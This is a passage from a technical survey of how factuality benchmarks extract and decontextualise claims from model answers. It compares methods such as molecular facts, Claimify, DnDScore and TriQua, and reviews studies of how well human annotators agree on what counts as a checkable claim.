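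Unlike the extractors that keep every attribution, AVeriTeC removes the speaker from a claim unless the point is to find out whether the person said it. One annotator wrote that the Nigerian politician Peter Obi had claimed certain figures for government spending. The guidelines list this as a mistake because the fact-checkers had investigated the figures, not whether Obi cited them. Another annotator wrote only "Abolish all charter schools". The correct version is "Joe Biden wants to abolish all charter schools", because the fact-checkers had investigated Biden's position.

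In both cases, the fact-checkers' article showed the annotators which claim was at issue. A factuality benchmark has no such article, so its extractor has to work from the prompt and the answer. The benchmark can still copy the use of separate fields. The researchers know when they ran the model, so they can record the date and pass it to the checker with each claim. Without the date, a checker who sees only "Israel already had 50% of its population vaccinated" is no better off than with the earlier datasets.

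### Automatic rewriting for whole documents

Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, tried to automate this work. They used the 1,231 AVeriTeC claims for which they could retrieve the text of the original post or article. Their system works in four steps:

1. A summarisation model picks out the most central sentences of the document, and a second model removes those that repeat one another.
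2. For each name, pronoun, noun and verb in a sentence, the system generates a question and looks for the answer in the whole document. It turns the answers into short statements.
3. Choi and colleagues' trained model rewrites the sentence with these statements as context.
4. A classifier trained on the ClaimBuster data selects the most check-worthy sentence.

The system rewrote only 122 sentences (10%). It classified another 122 as impossible to rewrite and the other 987 (80%) as needing no added context, so it left those unchanged. In Choi and colleagues' data, people edited 60% of sentences. Part of the difference arises because the system never rewrites a document's opening sentence. But the rewriting model was trained on Wikipedia and tended to miss necessary edits even there, and many of these documents were Twitter and Facebook posts. Many of the 987 sentences may therefore have needed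 context that they didn't get.

The published examples show that a rewrite can leave some references unresolved. In one, the system changed "He has publicly stated that he sympathized with their cause" to begin with "President Obama", but left "their" in place because the document never identified the group. The sentence also mentions "his 2008 State of the Union address". George W. Bush gave that address, so either the document was wrong or the system replaced "He" with the wrong president. A checker who saw only the rewritten claim couldn't tell which. In another, the system expanded "During the attack" to "During the attack on Washington D.C." but did not add a date or explain what "the request" in the same sentence was.

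Rewriting slightly improved the search for evidence. Deng and colleagues used sentences from 149 documents as search queries. The system had rewritten 21 of these queries, and search results improved for 17 of them. Across all 149, precision rose by an average of 1.08 percentage points.

The final claims shared little wording with the human annotators' claims. They scored 26.4 out of 100 on a measure of shared character sequences, compared with 25.9 for the same sentences before rewriting. Low scores were partly unavoidable because the annotators took some details from the fact-checkers' articles, and those details were not in the original document.

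Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025) raised the score to 28.3 in *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, using a newer method in which a language model identifies the unclear parts of a sentence, finds the phrases that clarify them, and then rewrites the sentence. They also tested the method on Choi and colleagues' Wikipedia data, where a rewrite needs only about six extra words from a context that averages 137. With GPT-4o, the method scored 0.50 on a measure of how well the edits match the annotators', compared with 0.37 for a simple prompt and 0.52 for the trained T5 model. T5's small lead doesn't show that its rewrites were clearer, because it had been trained on 11,000 examples to edit as the annotators did.

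### Rewriting the sentence about the Hoover Dam

The third sentence of the example from the start was "Officials said last year that it supplies power to more than a million people." An extractor can rewrite it one expression at a time:

- **"It"** becomes "the Hoover Dam", which the user's question identifies.
- **"Last year"** becomes "in 2025" if the model gave the answer in 2026. The text doesn't contain this date, so the benchmark has to supply it.
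- **"Officials"** has to stay, because neither the question nor the answer indicates who they were.

The result is "Officials said in 2025 that the Hoover Dam supplies power to more than a million people." If the extractor also lists the figure as a separate claim, that claim needs a date too, because the number can change.

A language model might replace "officials" with the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam. This would be a reasonable guess, but the officials could equally have worked for the state of Nevada or a power company. If a Nevada agency gave the figure, the rewritten claim would be false even though the answer was true. Metropolitansky and Larson found unsupported additions of this kind when they had a model add all the available context to claims from 80 sentences. Its output was correct for 76 of them. In three of the four failures, it had added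 information that was in neither the question nor the context, such as the full form of the abbreviation "EVSE".

Leaving "officials" in place arguably satisfies Choi and colleagues' definition, because a reader can take it to mean "some officials" without changing the truth conditions. It would also pass *TriQua*'s test for self-contained claims. A model judge looks for pronouns, relative dates and other expressions that point outside the claim, but fails the claim only if the source text resolves them. Between 94% and 98% of *TriQua*'s own claims passed this test, but some may still be too vague to check.

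Other extractors would be stricter. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* allows the model to use only the question and the context. If several reasonable meanings remain, the model has to answer "Cannot be decontextualized". Claimify likewise drops sentences that it can't disambiguate. Each model has to decide whether "officials" is ambiguous in this sense or merely unspecific. *CommunityFact*'s rules are clearer on this point, because they forbid omitting an organisation needed to identify the claim. An extractor that followed them strictly would discard the attributed claim, and the checker would see the figure of a million people only if the extractor had also listed it as a separate claim.

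## How much context a claim should carry

A claim can be easy to read and still have too little context to check. "Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships" contains no pronouns or relative dates, but more than one person has that name. An extractor could add her nationality, profession, date of birth and former club. Each addition makes her easier to identify but gives the checker another detail to confirm.

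Researchers have proposed four ways to handle the context a claim needs. An extractor can add just enough to identify what the claim is about, or add only the details that would change the verdict. It can also keep the claim short and pass the context to the checker separately, or attach each detail as a labelled qualifier that can be right or wrong on its own.

### Just enough to identify the subject

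The lightest form of rewriting replaces only pronouns. *Enoki* (2026), a system for detecting false statements in model output, includes a test in which, before claim extraction, a program replaced pronouns with the names they referred to. Detection scores rose by 0.25 to 3.05 points out of 100 in four of six comparisons and fell by about half a point or less in the other two, so the step is optional in *Enoki*.

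Replacing a pronoun with a name doesn't help if two people share the name. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use the example of an answer that credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with the athletics medal. If the claim gives only her name, evidence about another Ann Jansson can make it look true. They propose two criteria for how much to add:

- **Decontextuality:** read alone, the claim must mean what it meant in the answer, so it has to single out the right people, events and circumstances.
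- **Minimality:** among the versions that meet this condition, the extractor should choose the one that the most documents would fully support.

If M is the set of valid rewrites and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support a rewrite m, the best rewrite is

m* = argmax over m in M of |E(m)|

The first criterion is the same as Choi and colleagues' definition, but Gunjal and Durrett expect it to require more detail than it did in earlier work. "Ann Jansson won a medal" fails it. Identifying her as "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" meets both criteria. Adding her date of birth and her club, Hammarby IF, would meet the first but not the second, because few documents about her mention her birthday. For the same reason, "rugby player" is a better description of Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys".

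Taken literally, the minimality criterion cannot be used to choose between versions of a false claim, because no document supports any of them. An extractor therefore has to decide how much context to include as if the claim were true.

Gunjal and Durrett approximate the criteria with two GPT-4 prompts. The first has the model name the claim's main subject, recall whether anyone else has that name, and choose a type of detail that would tell them apart. For the film producer David Heyman, the model should choose occupation over nationality, because his namesake, the chairman of a public body, is also British. The second prompt has the model take a detail of that type from the answer and add it to the claim. The method assumes that only one name in a claim is ambiguous.

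The test used 726 claims from biographies in which language models had mixed up people with similar names, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. The checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone who shared the name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page.

| Rewriting method | Average claim length | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, supported claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims |
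|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (atomic claims) | 7.6 words | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| SAFE's revision prompt | 9.9 words | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Simple prompt to add context | 15.6 words | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 words | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

Every form of rewriting improved accuracy, largely because fewer claims matched the wrong person. Without rewriting, 16.2% of all claims were true of the right person but also matched someone else's page. That share fell to 9.2% with molecular facts and 7.9% with the simple prompt.

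The results don't clearly favour molecular facts over the simple prompt, which had the highest overall accuracy. Molecular facts did better on unsupported claims, which matter most to a benchmark meant to catch errors. But the published error rates imply that only about 116 of the 726 claims were unsupported, so the 5.2-point lead is about six claims. Even with molecular facts, the checker accepted 61% of the unsupported claims.

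Gunjal and Durrett also measured the harm from adding too much context. They took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and looked for rewrites that had added a second fact from the same answer. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". GPT-4 then wrote an article that supported the other facts in the answer but left out the added one, here that the album was a compilation. If the checker accepted the original claim but rejected the rewrite, the added detail had caused the rejection, even though the article supported the release date.

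This happened to 3.9% of the claims with SAFE's prompt and 13.4% with the simple prompt. Some additions were necessary, such as "In the US" in a claim that all taxes are due by April 15. After reading the cases, Gunjal and Durrett concluded that needless additions affected 1.7% of all claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple prompt. In a biography with 30 claims, this would be about half a claim and three claims respectively.

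These figures show only how often a rewrite could misplace an error, because GPT-4 wrote the articles specifically to omit the added detail, which real evidence would often contain. The experiment also left out molecular facts. In a separate check of 25 claims, human reviewers found that molecular facts added the right amount of context in 13 cases, SAFE's prompt in 6 and the simple prompt in 4. SAFE's prompt never added too much, but it left the other 19 claims ambiguous.

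Besides names, a claim may need the conditions under which it holds. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is safe for adults with healthy kidneys" can have different verdicts even if the drug is known. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) argue that existing extractors suit medical answers poorly because medical facts often depend on such conditions. Their extractor keeps the condition in the claim and found up to three times as many valid facts as existing methods. Gunjal and Durrett's first criterion also requires conditions, but their prompts cover only ambiguity in the main subject.

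### Whatever would change the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people can't reliably tell whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete even if the source sentence was about his views in a podcast episode on electric vehicles. A checker might then find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and reject the claim, although the source sentence was correct.

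In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, the claim is that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. Only the US Supreme Court fits that description, so the checker doesn't need the name. They conclude that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict.

To test this, they compare a claim C with C-max, a version that includes as much context as possible. C-max has to entail C. For John Smith, it would say that he supports government regulations in the latest episode of Jane Doe's podcast on electric vehicles. The test has three steps:

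1. A model writes C-max, or decides that C already contains all the available context.
2. The system searches for evidence separately for each version. The results for C are E-C, and those for C-max are E-max.
3. A model checks whether E-C supports C and whether E-max supports C-max. If E-C supports C, the model also checks whether E-C supports C-max.

The table shows how often each of the seven possible outcomes occurred with Google Search for Claimify and three other extractors: SAFE, VERISCORE and DnD. DnD splits and rewrites sentences with a single prompt.

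| Outcome | E-C supports C | E-max supports C-max | E-C supports C-max | Desirable? | Claimify | Other extractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C already has full context | – | – | – | Yes | 16.3% | 10.4–13.2% |
| Both supported, and C's evidence is enough for both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 47.6% | 48.2–51.2% |
| Both supported, but C's evidence doesn't fit C-max | Yes | Yes | No | No | 7.9% | 8.6–9.8% |
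| C-max supported only by C's evidence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5.8% | 5.3–6.2% |
| Only C supported | Yes | No | No | No | 6.5% | 7.0–7.4% |
| Only C-max supported | No | Yes | – | No | 5.0% | 4.5–5.9% |
| Neither supported | No | No | – | Yes | 10.8% | 9.8–11.2% |

The John Smith example belongs in the row where only C-max has support. The Ann Jansson example belongs in the row where only C has support, because the evidence for the short claim is about someone else.

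Two versions of a claim can also get the same verdict for different reasons. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence calls Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies, and an extractor reduces it to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might find a John Miller who designs buildings. The short claim and the full one would then both have support, but the evidence for the short claim would be about a different person.

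Metropolitansky and Larson applied the test to 49,791 claims. With Google Search, the verdicts on C and C-max differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, 11.9% of VERISCORE's, 12.5% of SAFE's and 13.0% of DnD's. Desirable outcomes made up 80.6% of Claimify's results and 78.2% to 78.4% of the others'. With Bing, Claimify scored 80.5% and VERISCORE 79.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Much of Claimify's lead comes from claims that already had full context, which count as desirable without any search. Among claims that lacked context, about 77% of Claimify's were desirable, compared with 75% to 76% for the others. The four extractors therefore differ little on this test, although they differ widely in which statements they select.

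The test also treats the fullest version, C-max, as the standard, which is questionable because extra details can cause errors. Metropolitansky and Larson instructed the checking model to reject a statement if the evidence left any part of it unsupported. When the evidence supports only the short claim, that claim may have lacked necessary context, as with Ann Jansson, or C-max may have included a harmless detail that the search didn't confirm, as with the Blackpink compilation. The test can't distinguish these cases, so the 11.5% to 13.0% may overstate how often missing context led to a wrong verdict.

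Some of the differences probably come from the search. For 5% to 6% of claims, the search for C-max missed supporting evidence that the search for C had found. Longer queries can evidently produce worse results, which must also explain some of the cases where only C had support.

A vague claim can also pass the test if the checker finds no support for either that claim or its fuller version, so a claim that nobody could check would count as adequately decontextualised.

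The test is more useful for comparing extractors than for deciding what to put in a particular claim, because an extractor would have to write both versions and run a search for each to determine whether the missing context mattered.

### Context alongside the claim

Adding context to a claim makes it less clear what the checker is supposed to judge. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025), in *DNDSCORE*, illustrate this with a generated biography that calls the filmmaker Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting this sentence gives three claims:

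- "He was a director" (true).
- "He worked in 1930s cinema" (false).
- "He was highly influential in the field of directing" (true).

The sentence has a factual precision of 2/3. If an extractor adds context to each claim, the first becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The other two also mention the 1930s, so all three are false and the precision drops to 0.

Rewriting the sentence before splitting it causes a different problem. The rewritten sentence describes Tarantino as an American filmmaker, which becomes a fourth claim. This claim is true, so precision rises to 3/4, but an earlier sentence in the biography already stated it, so the fact is counted twice. The same sentence can therefore score 67%, 0% or 75%, depending on how the extractor handles context.

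Wanner and colleagues avoid this by keeping two versions of each claim. Their DnD prompt produces a list of short claims and a matching list of rewritten ones. In the DnDScore method, the checker receives the reference document and both versions of the claim, with instructions to judge only the short one and use the rewritten one as context. For "He was a director", the context identifies "he" as Tarantino, but the error about the 1930s shouldn't count against the claim.

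The method also helps when the added detail is true. In an example about the actor Liam Neeson, DnD rewrites "'Schindler's List' is a film" as "'Schindler's List' is a film directed by Steven Spielberg". A checker given only the rewritten claim would also have to confirm the director, which a separate claim in the list already covers.

Wanner and colleagues found that judging claims this way changes some verdicts and therefore the scores, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Metropolitansky and Larson tested DnD's claims with an ordinary checker instead of DnDScore, so their results don't show whether the new verdicts are better.

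A harder problem is that context can either identify who a claim is about or limit what the claim means. It identifies the person in the "Quentin Tarantino" example, while in the John Smith example the podcast episode limits the claim. If the checker treats the episode as background and judges only "supports government regulations", it may still reject the claim because of Smith's views on healthcare. If it treats the episode as a limit, it is judging the context as well as the short claim. The instruction to use "relevant context" leaves this choice to the checker.

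A simpler option is to give the checker the entire answer, as OpenAI does. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) does this too. One model lists claims that should make sense on their own, and another receives each claim with the full answer and judges the claim correct, incorrect or not verifiable. The extractor doesn't have to predict which details will matter, so it can keep each claim short. However, the checker has to find the relevant passage, and it might rely on a mistake elsewhere in the answer.

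A benchmark that searches the web needs the rewritten claim even if it also passes context to the checker, because "He was a director" is useless as a search query. Wanner and colleagues largely avoided this problem with biographies by using each person's Wikipedia page as the reference.

### Details attached as qualifiers

*TriQua* keeps context inside the claim but gives it a structure. A simple fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. A complex fact adds m qualifiers, each with a label q and a value v:

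((subject, relation, object), {(q₁, v₁), …, (qₘ, vₘ)})

The French population figure, for example, has two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. TriQua joins the triple and its qualifiers into one search query, so the search keeps the context. Once the checker has marked any unsupported parts, the score is

supported units / total units

where the triple counts as one unit and so does each qualifier.

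Suppose an answer states this population figure and that France is in Europe, and only the year is wrong. VERISCORE extracts two claims, one of them false, so precision is 50%. TriQua counts four units, three of them correct, so precision is 75%. RefChecker, an earlier system that turns everything into triples, would also give 75%. But one of its triples gives France's population as 64.5 million without the year or the exclusion, so the checker might compare it with a figure for a different year or territory.

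*TriQua* compares scores from TriQua, RefChecker and VERISCORE with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies from Min and colleagues. With the main model tested, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.082 for TriQua, 0.085 for RefChecker and 0.090 for VERISCORE, so TriQua's advantage over VERISCORE was less than one percentage point per biography. TriQua also had the smallest error with each of the four other models.

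This advantage depends on scoring the details separately. Without this, TriQua's error was slightly larger than VERISCORE's. Counting repeated units only once also matters. From a sentence saying that Ronaldo won two trophies at the football club Corinthians, TriQua extracts one fact for each trophy, both with the club as a qualifier. Counting the club twice in such cases raises the average error to 0.085, which is no better than RefChecker's.

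The comparison also probably favours methods that give separate credit for details, because the scores come from Min and colleagues' annotators, who judged atomic facts and could reject a date while still accepting the fact it belonged to. The result shows that TriQua reproduces this way of counting well, but not that a benchmark should count this way.

Partial credit is most reasonable when a detail could be removed without changing the rest. For example, an answer that gets an award right but names the wrong co-winner is still mostly correct. Partial credit is harder to defend when the qualifier is a condition. If a drug is safe only for adults, an answer that says it is safe for children makes a dangerous mistake, but could still earn half the credit if TriQua stores "for children" as a qualifier.

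TriQua may also separate details that identify a person from the claims that need them. Under its rules, a general property of the subject should become a separate fact. Ann Jansson's profession would probably go into one triple and her medal into another, and the medal triple would name her without showing which Ann Jansson she was. Other rules in the prompt require enough detail to make phrases such as "the president" unambiguous, but they don't cover full names that two people share.

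More parts also give the checker more reasons to reject a claim. *TriQua* includes a test on short claims with evidence already available, in which each system gave the original claim a single verdict, without partial credit. Judging the claim without splitting it scored highest, at 86.2 out of 100 with the main model and 87.6 with a smaller one, compared with 85.9 and 83.5 for TriQua. TriQua rejected too many true claims because one unsupported part was enough to reject the whole claim.

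### Whether a model may fill gaps from its own knowledge

Readers can't always tell from the question and answer that a name is ambiguous. For example, a sentence about George Town may not show that there is one in the Cayman Islands and another in Malaysia. Gunjal and Durrett therefore tell the model to use its "world knowledge" to list other people or places with the same name.

Metropolitansky and Larson object that this can introduce errors, because the model relies on information from its training instead of the sentence and its context. They also object that it forces the model to choose one meaning even when the text is ambiguous. Claimify expands a partial name or an abbreviation only if the question or context contains the full form. The prompts for *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* and *TriQua* have similar rules.

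The objection is only partly fair to Gunjal and Durrett's method. The model uses its memory to identify an ambiguous name and select the kind of detail that would help, but the second prompt instructs it to take the detail itself from the answer. If the model follows these instructions, it might use its memory to select occupation as the detail to add for Charles Osgood, but it would take "commentator" from the answer.

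A model that adds context to a claim may also correct the answer's mistake. Suppose an answer says that the footballer Ann Jansson won a medal that was actually won by an athlete of the same name. If the model writes "Ann Jansson, the athlete", the claim becomes true and the mistake disappears. A model with more knowledge of the subject could therefore hide errors that a less knowledgeable one would preserve.

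The model's memory is also least reliable for obscure people, whose namesakes it may never have come across. Gunjal and Durrett found that every method's accuracy dropped sharply at the point where a biography switches from one person to another with the same name. Rewriting with SAFE's prompt or the simple prompt was worse than not rewriting, probably because the extractor attached the first person's details to a claim about the second. Molecular facts did 3.5% better than the best of the other rewriting methods. Rewrites based on Wikipedia's descriptions of the people did much better still.

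This suggests a safer method, in which the extractor looks up a name in a reference work to check whether anyone else has it, then uses only the question and answer to decide who is meant. If they don't make this clear, the extractor can record the claim as ambiguous. Like Claimify's rule, this would prevent the model from inventing a detail, but it wouldn't rely on the model's memory to notice that a name is shared.

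### A test that could decide between them

None of these studies compares all four approaches, and each uses a standard that suits its own question. Gunjal and Durrett check whether the evidence is about the right person. Metropolitansky and Larson check whether a claim gets the same verdict as its fullest version. Wanner and colleagues look at how verdicts and scores change, and *TriQua* measures how close scores are to human scores based on atomic facts.

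In a fair test, people would first read whole answers, research them and mark the exact words that were wrong. They would do this before an extractor split the text, so that their labels didn't favour one format. Researchers would then split the answers once and present the claims in four ways: with a minimal description, with all available context, with the context alongside, and with qualifiers. They could also test Metropolitansky and Larson's rule by adding context only where the human labels showed that it changed the verdict. This would give the best result the rule could achieve, since a working extractor wouldn't have those labels.

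The same checker would have to judge every format, once with identical evidence and once with evidence found by searching with each format. The first run would show which format is easiest to judge, and the second which leads to the best evidence. The main measures would be the share of real errors the checker found, the share of correct details it wrongly rejected, and how often it relied on evidence about the wrong person or event. A benchmark's average score can't replace these measures, because missed errors and false alarms can cancel out.

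A full test would need answers that include shared names, medical conditions, changing figures and reported opinions, as well as ordinary text where these problems are less common. Researchers could begin by running DnDScore and TriQua on Gunjal and Durrett's 726 claims, which already have human labels and a Wikipedia page for each namesake. But only about 116 of those claims are unsupported, and an accuracy of 39% on them has a margin of error of about ±9 points. That is too wide to rank methods that differ by five points, so the full test would need several times as many unsupported claims.

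## Whether people agree on what is checkable

Researchers usually judge claim extractors against human labels. Those labels are a neutral standard only if other trained people, given the same instructions, would choose much the same ones. Annotators agree well on clear cases and poorly on borderline ones. They agree even less when they must mark the exact words of a claim or count the claims in a sentence. A benchmark that settles these disputes by majority vote, or by one person's ruling, therefore adopts a particular group's convention about what counts as a checkable claim.

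### Deciding whether a sentence contains a claim

The simplest task is a yes-or-no decision about each sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson collected such decisions for the 6,490 sentences in their Copilot answers. The three annotators were one of the paper's two authors and two colleagues from the same research group who had not worked on Claimify. They practised on two sets of nine answers, with about 150 sentences per set, and discussed their disagreements after each set. Alpha rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.54 in the second, then to 0.72 on the remaining answers, each of which two of the three annotators labelled independently.

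Discussion probably explains much of the rise, though the practice rounds were small and each used different answers. But discussion also teaches people a shared convention, and another team could reasonably have chosen a different one. Under the written guidelines, a model's statement that its search found nothing is not a factual claim. A sentence of general advice contains a factual claim if it mentions "Jane's experience at the Tech Networking Club", because a checker could verify that Jane had an experience there. Someone who hadn't read the guidelines might well decide both cases the other way.

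The annotators also recorded how confident they were. In the final round, both were confident about 82% of the sentences, and alpha for these was 0.86. Metropolitansky and Larson give no figure for the other 18%, but we can make a rough estimate. If 60% of the sentences in each group contained a claim, the two alphas imply that the annotators disagreed on about 13% of all sentences and 7% of those both were confident about. They would then have disagreed on about 44% of the rest, close to the 48% that guessing would produce.

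Either Metropolitansky or Larson settled every disagreement in the final round of labelling. The two then used the labels to compare several extractors, including their own, Claimify. On disputed sentences, the comparison therefore rewarded extractors for agreeing with one of Claimify's creators.

### Marking the words of a claim

Annotators have more to disagree about when they must find the claims themselves. For *ClaimPT* (Campos, Sequeira and colleagues, 2026), two people with backgrounds in communication studies annotated 1,308 Portuguese news articles. After two practice rounds, they examined every sentence of direct speech and marked claims and non-claims. A claim had to state a verifiable fact of public interest, while opinions and predictions were non-claims.

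Krippendorff's alpha needs a fixed list of items that everyone labels, and here each annotator could mark a passage that the other had skipped. Campos and colleagues therefore used an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × passages marked by both / (passages marked by A + passages marked by B)

Two markings counted as the same if their boundaries matched to within four characters. F1 between annotators was 0.50 for claims and 0.54 for non-claims. An F1 of 0.50 means that both annotators marked only about a third of the passages that at least one of them marked as a claim.

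Once the annotators agreed on a claim, they mostly agreed on its time (F1 0.93), the person or body making it (0.80) and the span of text that expressed it (0.76). They agreed much less on the claim's object, which is the specific target or proposition that the speaker asserts (0.44). An extractor has to decide what a claim asserts whenever it rewrites the claim to stand alone.

Some of the disagreement came from a rule based on newsroom practice. Journalists rely on certain official sources, so the guidelines told annotators to leave statements by those sources unmarked. A statement by the World Health Organization would normally stay unmarked, although the same words from a politician could count as a claim. The annotators applied this rule inconsistently, and some articles were marked by only one of them. The researchers later corrected this. Restricting the comparison to text that both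 annotators had annotated raised the F1 for claims from 0.50 to only 0.54, so the rule accounts for little of the disagreement.

The rule makes checkability depend on the speaker as well as the statement. That may be sensible for a newsroom that uses official bodies as evidence, but it would work poorly for a factuality benchmark, because a language model can attribute a statement to the World Health Organization that the organisation never made.

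### Counting the claims in a sentence

*An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues, 2025) reports that three linguists independently annotated 100 Hebrew sentences from the Israeli parliament and agreed on the set of claims in only 65. Of those 65, 56 contained a single claim, so agreement was probably rare for sentences with several.

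The linguists also labelled each claim as worth checking, not worth checking or not a factual proposition. All three chose the same labels for 57% of the 65 sentences with an agreed set of claims, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.58. No single linguist was responsible for the disagreement, since each one's average kappa with the other two was between 0.50 and 0.63. If the other 35 sentences count as disagreements, all three agreed on 37 of the 100 sentences.

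Full agreement fell to 31% of the 65 sentences when the comparison also included the type of claim, its source and how certain the speaker was. Agreement on expressions of time was 92%. As in the Portuguese study, people agreed much more often on when something was supposed to have happened than on whether it should be checked.

Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, studied how people split text when they extract everything. Two people separately listed the atomic facts in three German administrative documents. Their agreement still varied widely after several revisions of the guidelines. They differed over how finely to divide sentences with "and" or "if" (even "The dog was brown and very tall" could be one fact or two), and over whether to repeat a condition in every fact that depended on it.

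Schmidt and colleagues trace this to a conflict between making each fact self-contained and keeping it short. A self-contained fact has to include its context, which makes it long, while a short fact often depends on others without showing it. Three documents are too few to establish how often people disagree, but the same conflict divides the designers of automatic extractors.

### Fewer categories, higher agreement

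Konstantinovskiy and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through Full Fact's newsletter. The volunteers labelled 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of British political television programmes, with up to five people labelling each sentence. Alpha was 0.46 for the full set of seven categories. The researchers then tried two ways of converting the categories into "claim" and "not a claim":

| Categories counted as claims | Categories counted as non-claims | Categories left out | Alpha |
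|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Causes, laws, other claims, non-claims | Personal experience, predictions | 0.70 |
| Quantities, causes, laws, predictions | Personal experience, other claims, non-claims | None | 0.53 |

Both rows use the same volunteers' labels. Alpha is higher in the first row because that conversion avoids most of the difficult decisions, but it also labels "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility" a non-claim. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues chose the second conversion, despite its lower agreement, because fact-checkers didn't want to miss important claims.

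Both conversions hide the most common disagreement, between "other type of claim" and "not a claim", because they turn both categories into non-claims. This disagreement accounts for 668 (39%) of the 1,718 in the paper's table. Only 189 disagreements remain after the first conversion and 752 after the second. Yet "other type of claim" includes voting records, quotations and statements such as "She just lost a parliamentary vote", which a checker could look up in a minute.

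Konstantinovskiy and colleagues also kept a sentence in the final dataset only if at least three volunteers had labelled it and more than half of them agreed, which left 4,777 sentences. Systems evaluated on this dataset are therefore not tested on the excluded quarter of the material, which probably includes many of the hardest cases.

One volunteer on the project asked how to label a rhetorical question implying that unelected EU officials had banned the sale of bananas in large bunches. Full Fact answered that a question should be classified by the claim it implies. Goldin and colleagues typically labelled questions as not factual propositions, and Ni and colleagues' definition excludes facts that a sentence only implies. People trained on different rules could therefore disagree about the banana question without any of them making a mistake.

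### Judging finished claims

For *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, three of its authors judged lists of claims that four automatic methods had extracted from 25 answers. The lists covered 429 sentences, and the annotators didn't know which method had produced each list.

| Criterion | All three annotators agreed | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness: no fact appears twice | 92.9% | 0.88 |
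| Verifiability: a reliable source could settle the claim | 81.9% | 0.7 |
| Clarity: the claim makes sense alone and isn't trivial | 81.2% | 0.7 |
| Completeness: the list captures every verifiable fact | 80.8% | 0.5 |
| Coherence: the claim keeps the sentence's meaning | 73.6% | 0.5 |

The annotators agreed almost equally often on verifiability and completeness, but kappa was 0.7 for verifiability and only 0.5 for completeness, probably because they judged most lists complete, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Uniqueness was probably easy to judge because one of the four methods, FACTSCORE's, almost always produced repetitive lists, which gave the annotators many obvious cases.

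Annotators reached a kappa of 0.7 for verifiability, but they were judging claims that a model had already extracted and worded. The figure is limited evidence that people broadly agree on what is checkable, because it doesn't cover statements that all four methods left out. Annotators agreed less on completeness, which is the relevant criterion for those statements because it requires deciding which facts in the original sentence deserved a claim.

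### People without annotation training

Merpert, Furman and colleagues (2018), in *Is That Even Checkable?*, tested a much larger group of 3,357 people. They gave participants an extract from a fictional political speech and asked which of its eight statements contained checkable facts. On average, participants classified 69% of the statements correctly, or about five and a half. Guessing would get about four right.

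A short training session significantly improved the results. Participants also tended to do better if they were young, male or university-educated, or if they analysed data at work. Political affiliation slightly reduced people's ability to judge statements by named politicians.

A "correct" answer in this experiment is one that matches the researchers' classification, so training might have helped people recognise facts or taught them where the researchers drew the line. The effect of political affiliation is harder to explain as unfamiliarity with the rules, because the rules are the same for every speaker. This effect also means that annotators who share a political outlook might agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the sentence. Professional background may similarly affect agreement. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues cite a study by Hanto and Tostrup in which annotators trained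 in the natural sciences agreed about check-worthiness, while those from the humanities and medicine agreed less.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

The scores for Portuguese news (an F1 of 0.50) and Copilot's answers (an alpha of 0.72) can't be compared directly, because there is no fixed conversion between F1 and alpha. They therefore don't show that Portuguese news is harder to annotate than Copilot's answers.

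The same F1 can mean that annotators agree moderately or no more than chance would predict. If two annotators each mark 10 of 100 sentences as claims and have five in common, their F1 is 0.50, they agree on 90 sentences, and kappa is 0.44. If each marks 50 sentences and they have 25 in common, F1 is still 0.50, but they agree on only half of the 100 sentences and kappa is 0.

Agreement scores calculated with the same formula can also differ for reasons other than how clear the idea of a checkable statement is. Using the same definition, Joko and colleagues' annotators agreed more about one extractor's claims than about another's. Annotators' experience also matters, at least for rewriting, where Choi and colleagues' experts agreed more than their hired annotators about which sentences could stand alone.

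Genre probably affects agreement too. In a pilot sample, Campos and colleagues found the most claims in political and international news and very few in sports reports. When claims are rare, a few disputed passages have a large effect on kappa. However, none of these studies compared agreement across genres using the same annotators and rules, so the effect of genre alone is unknown.

### The dispute over whether fact-checkers can isolate facts

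All of these studies assume that some statements are checkable and that careful people can find them. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, challenge this assumption for political journalism. They object that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as one fact, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. In their view, these practices make sense only if facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. A fact-checker who believes this will see a politician's different reading of events as a lie, when it may be part of a genuine political disagreement.

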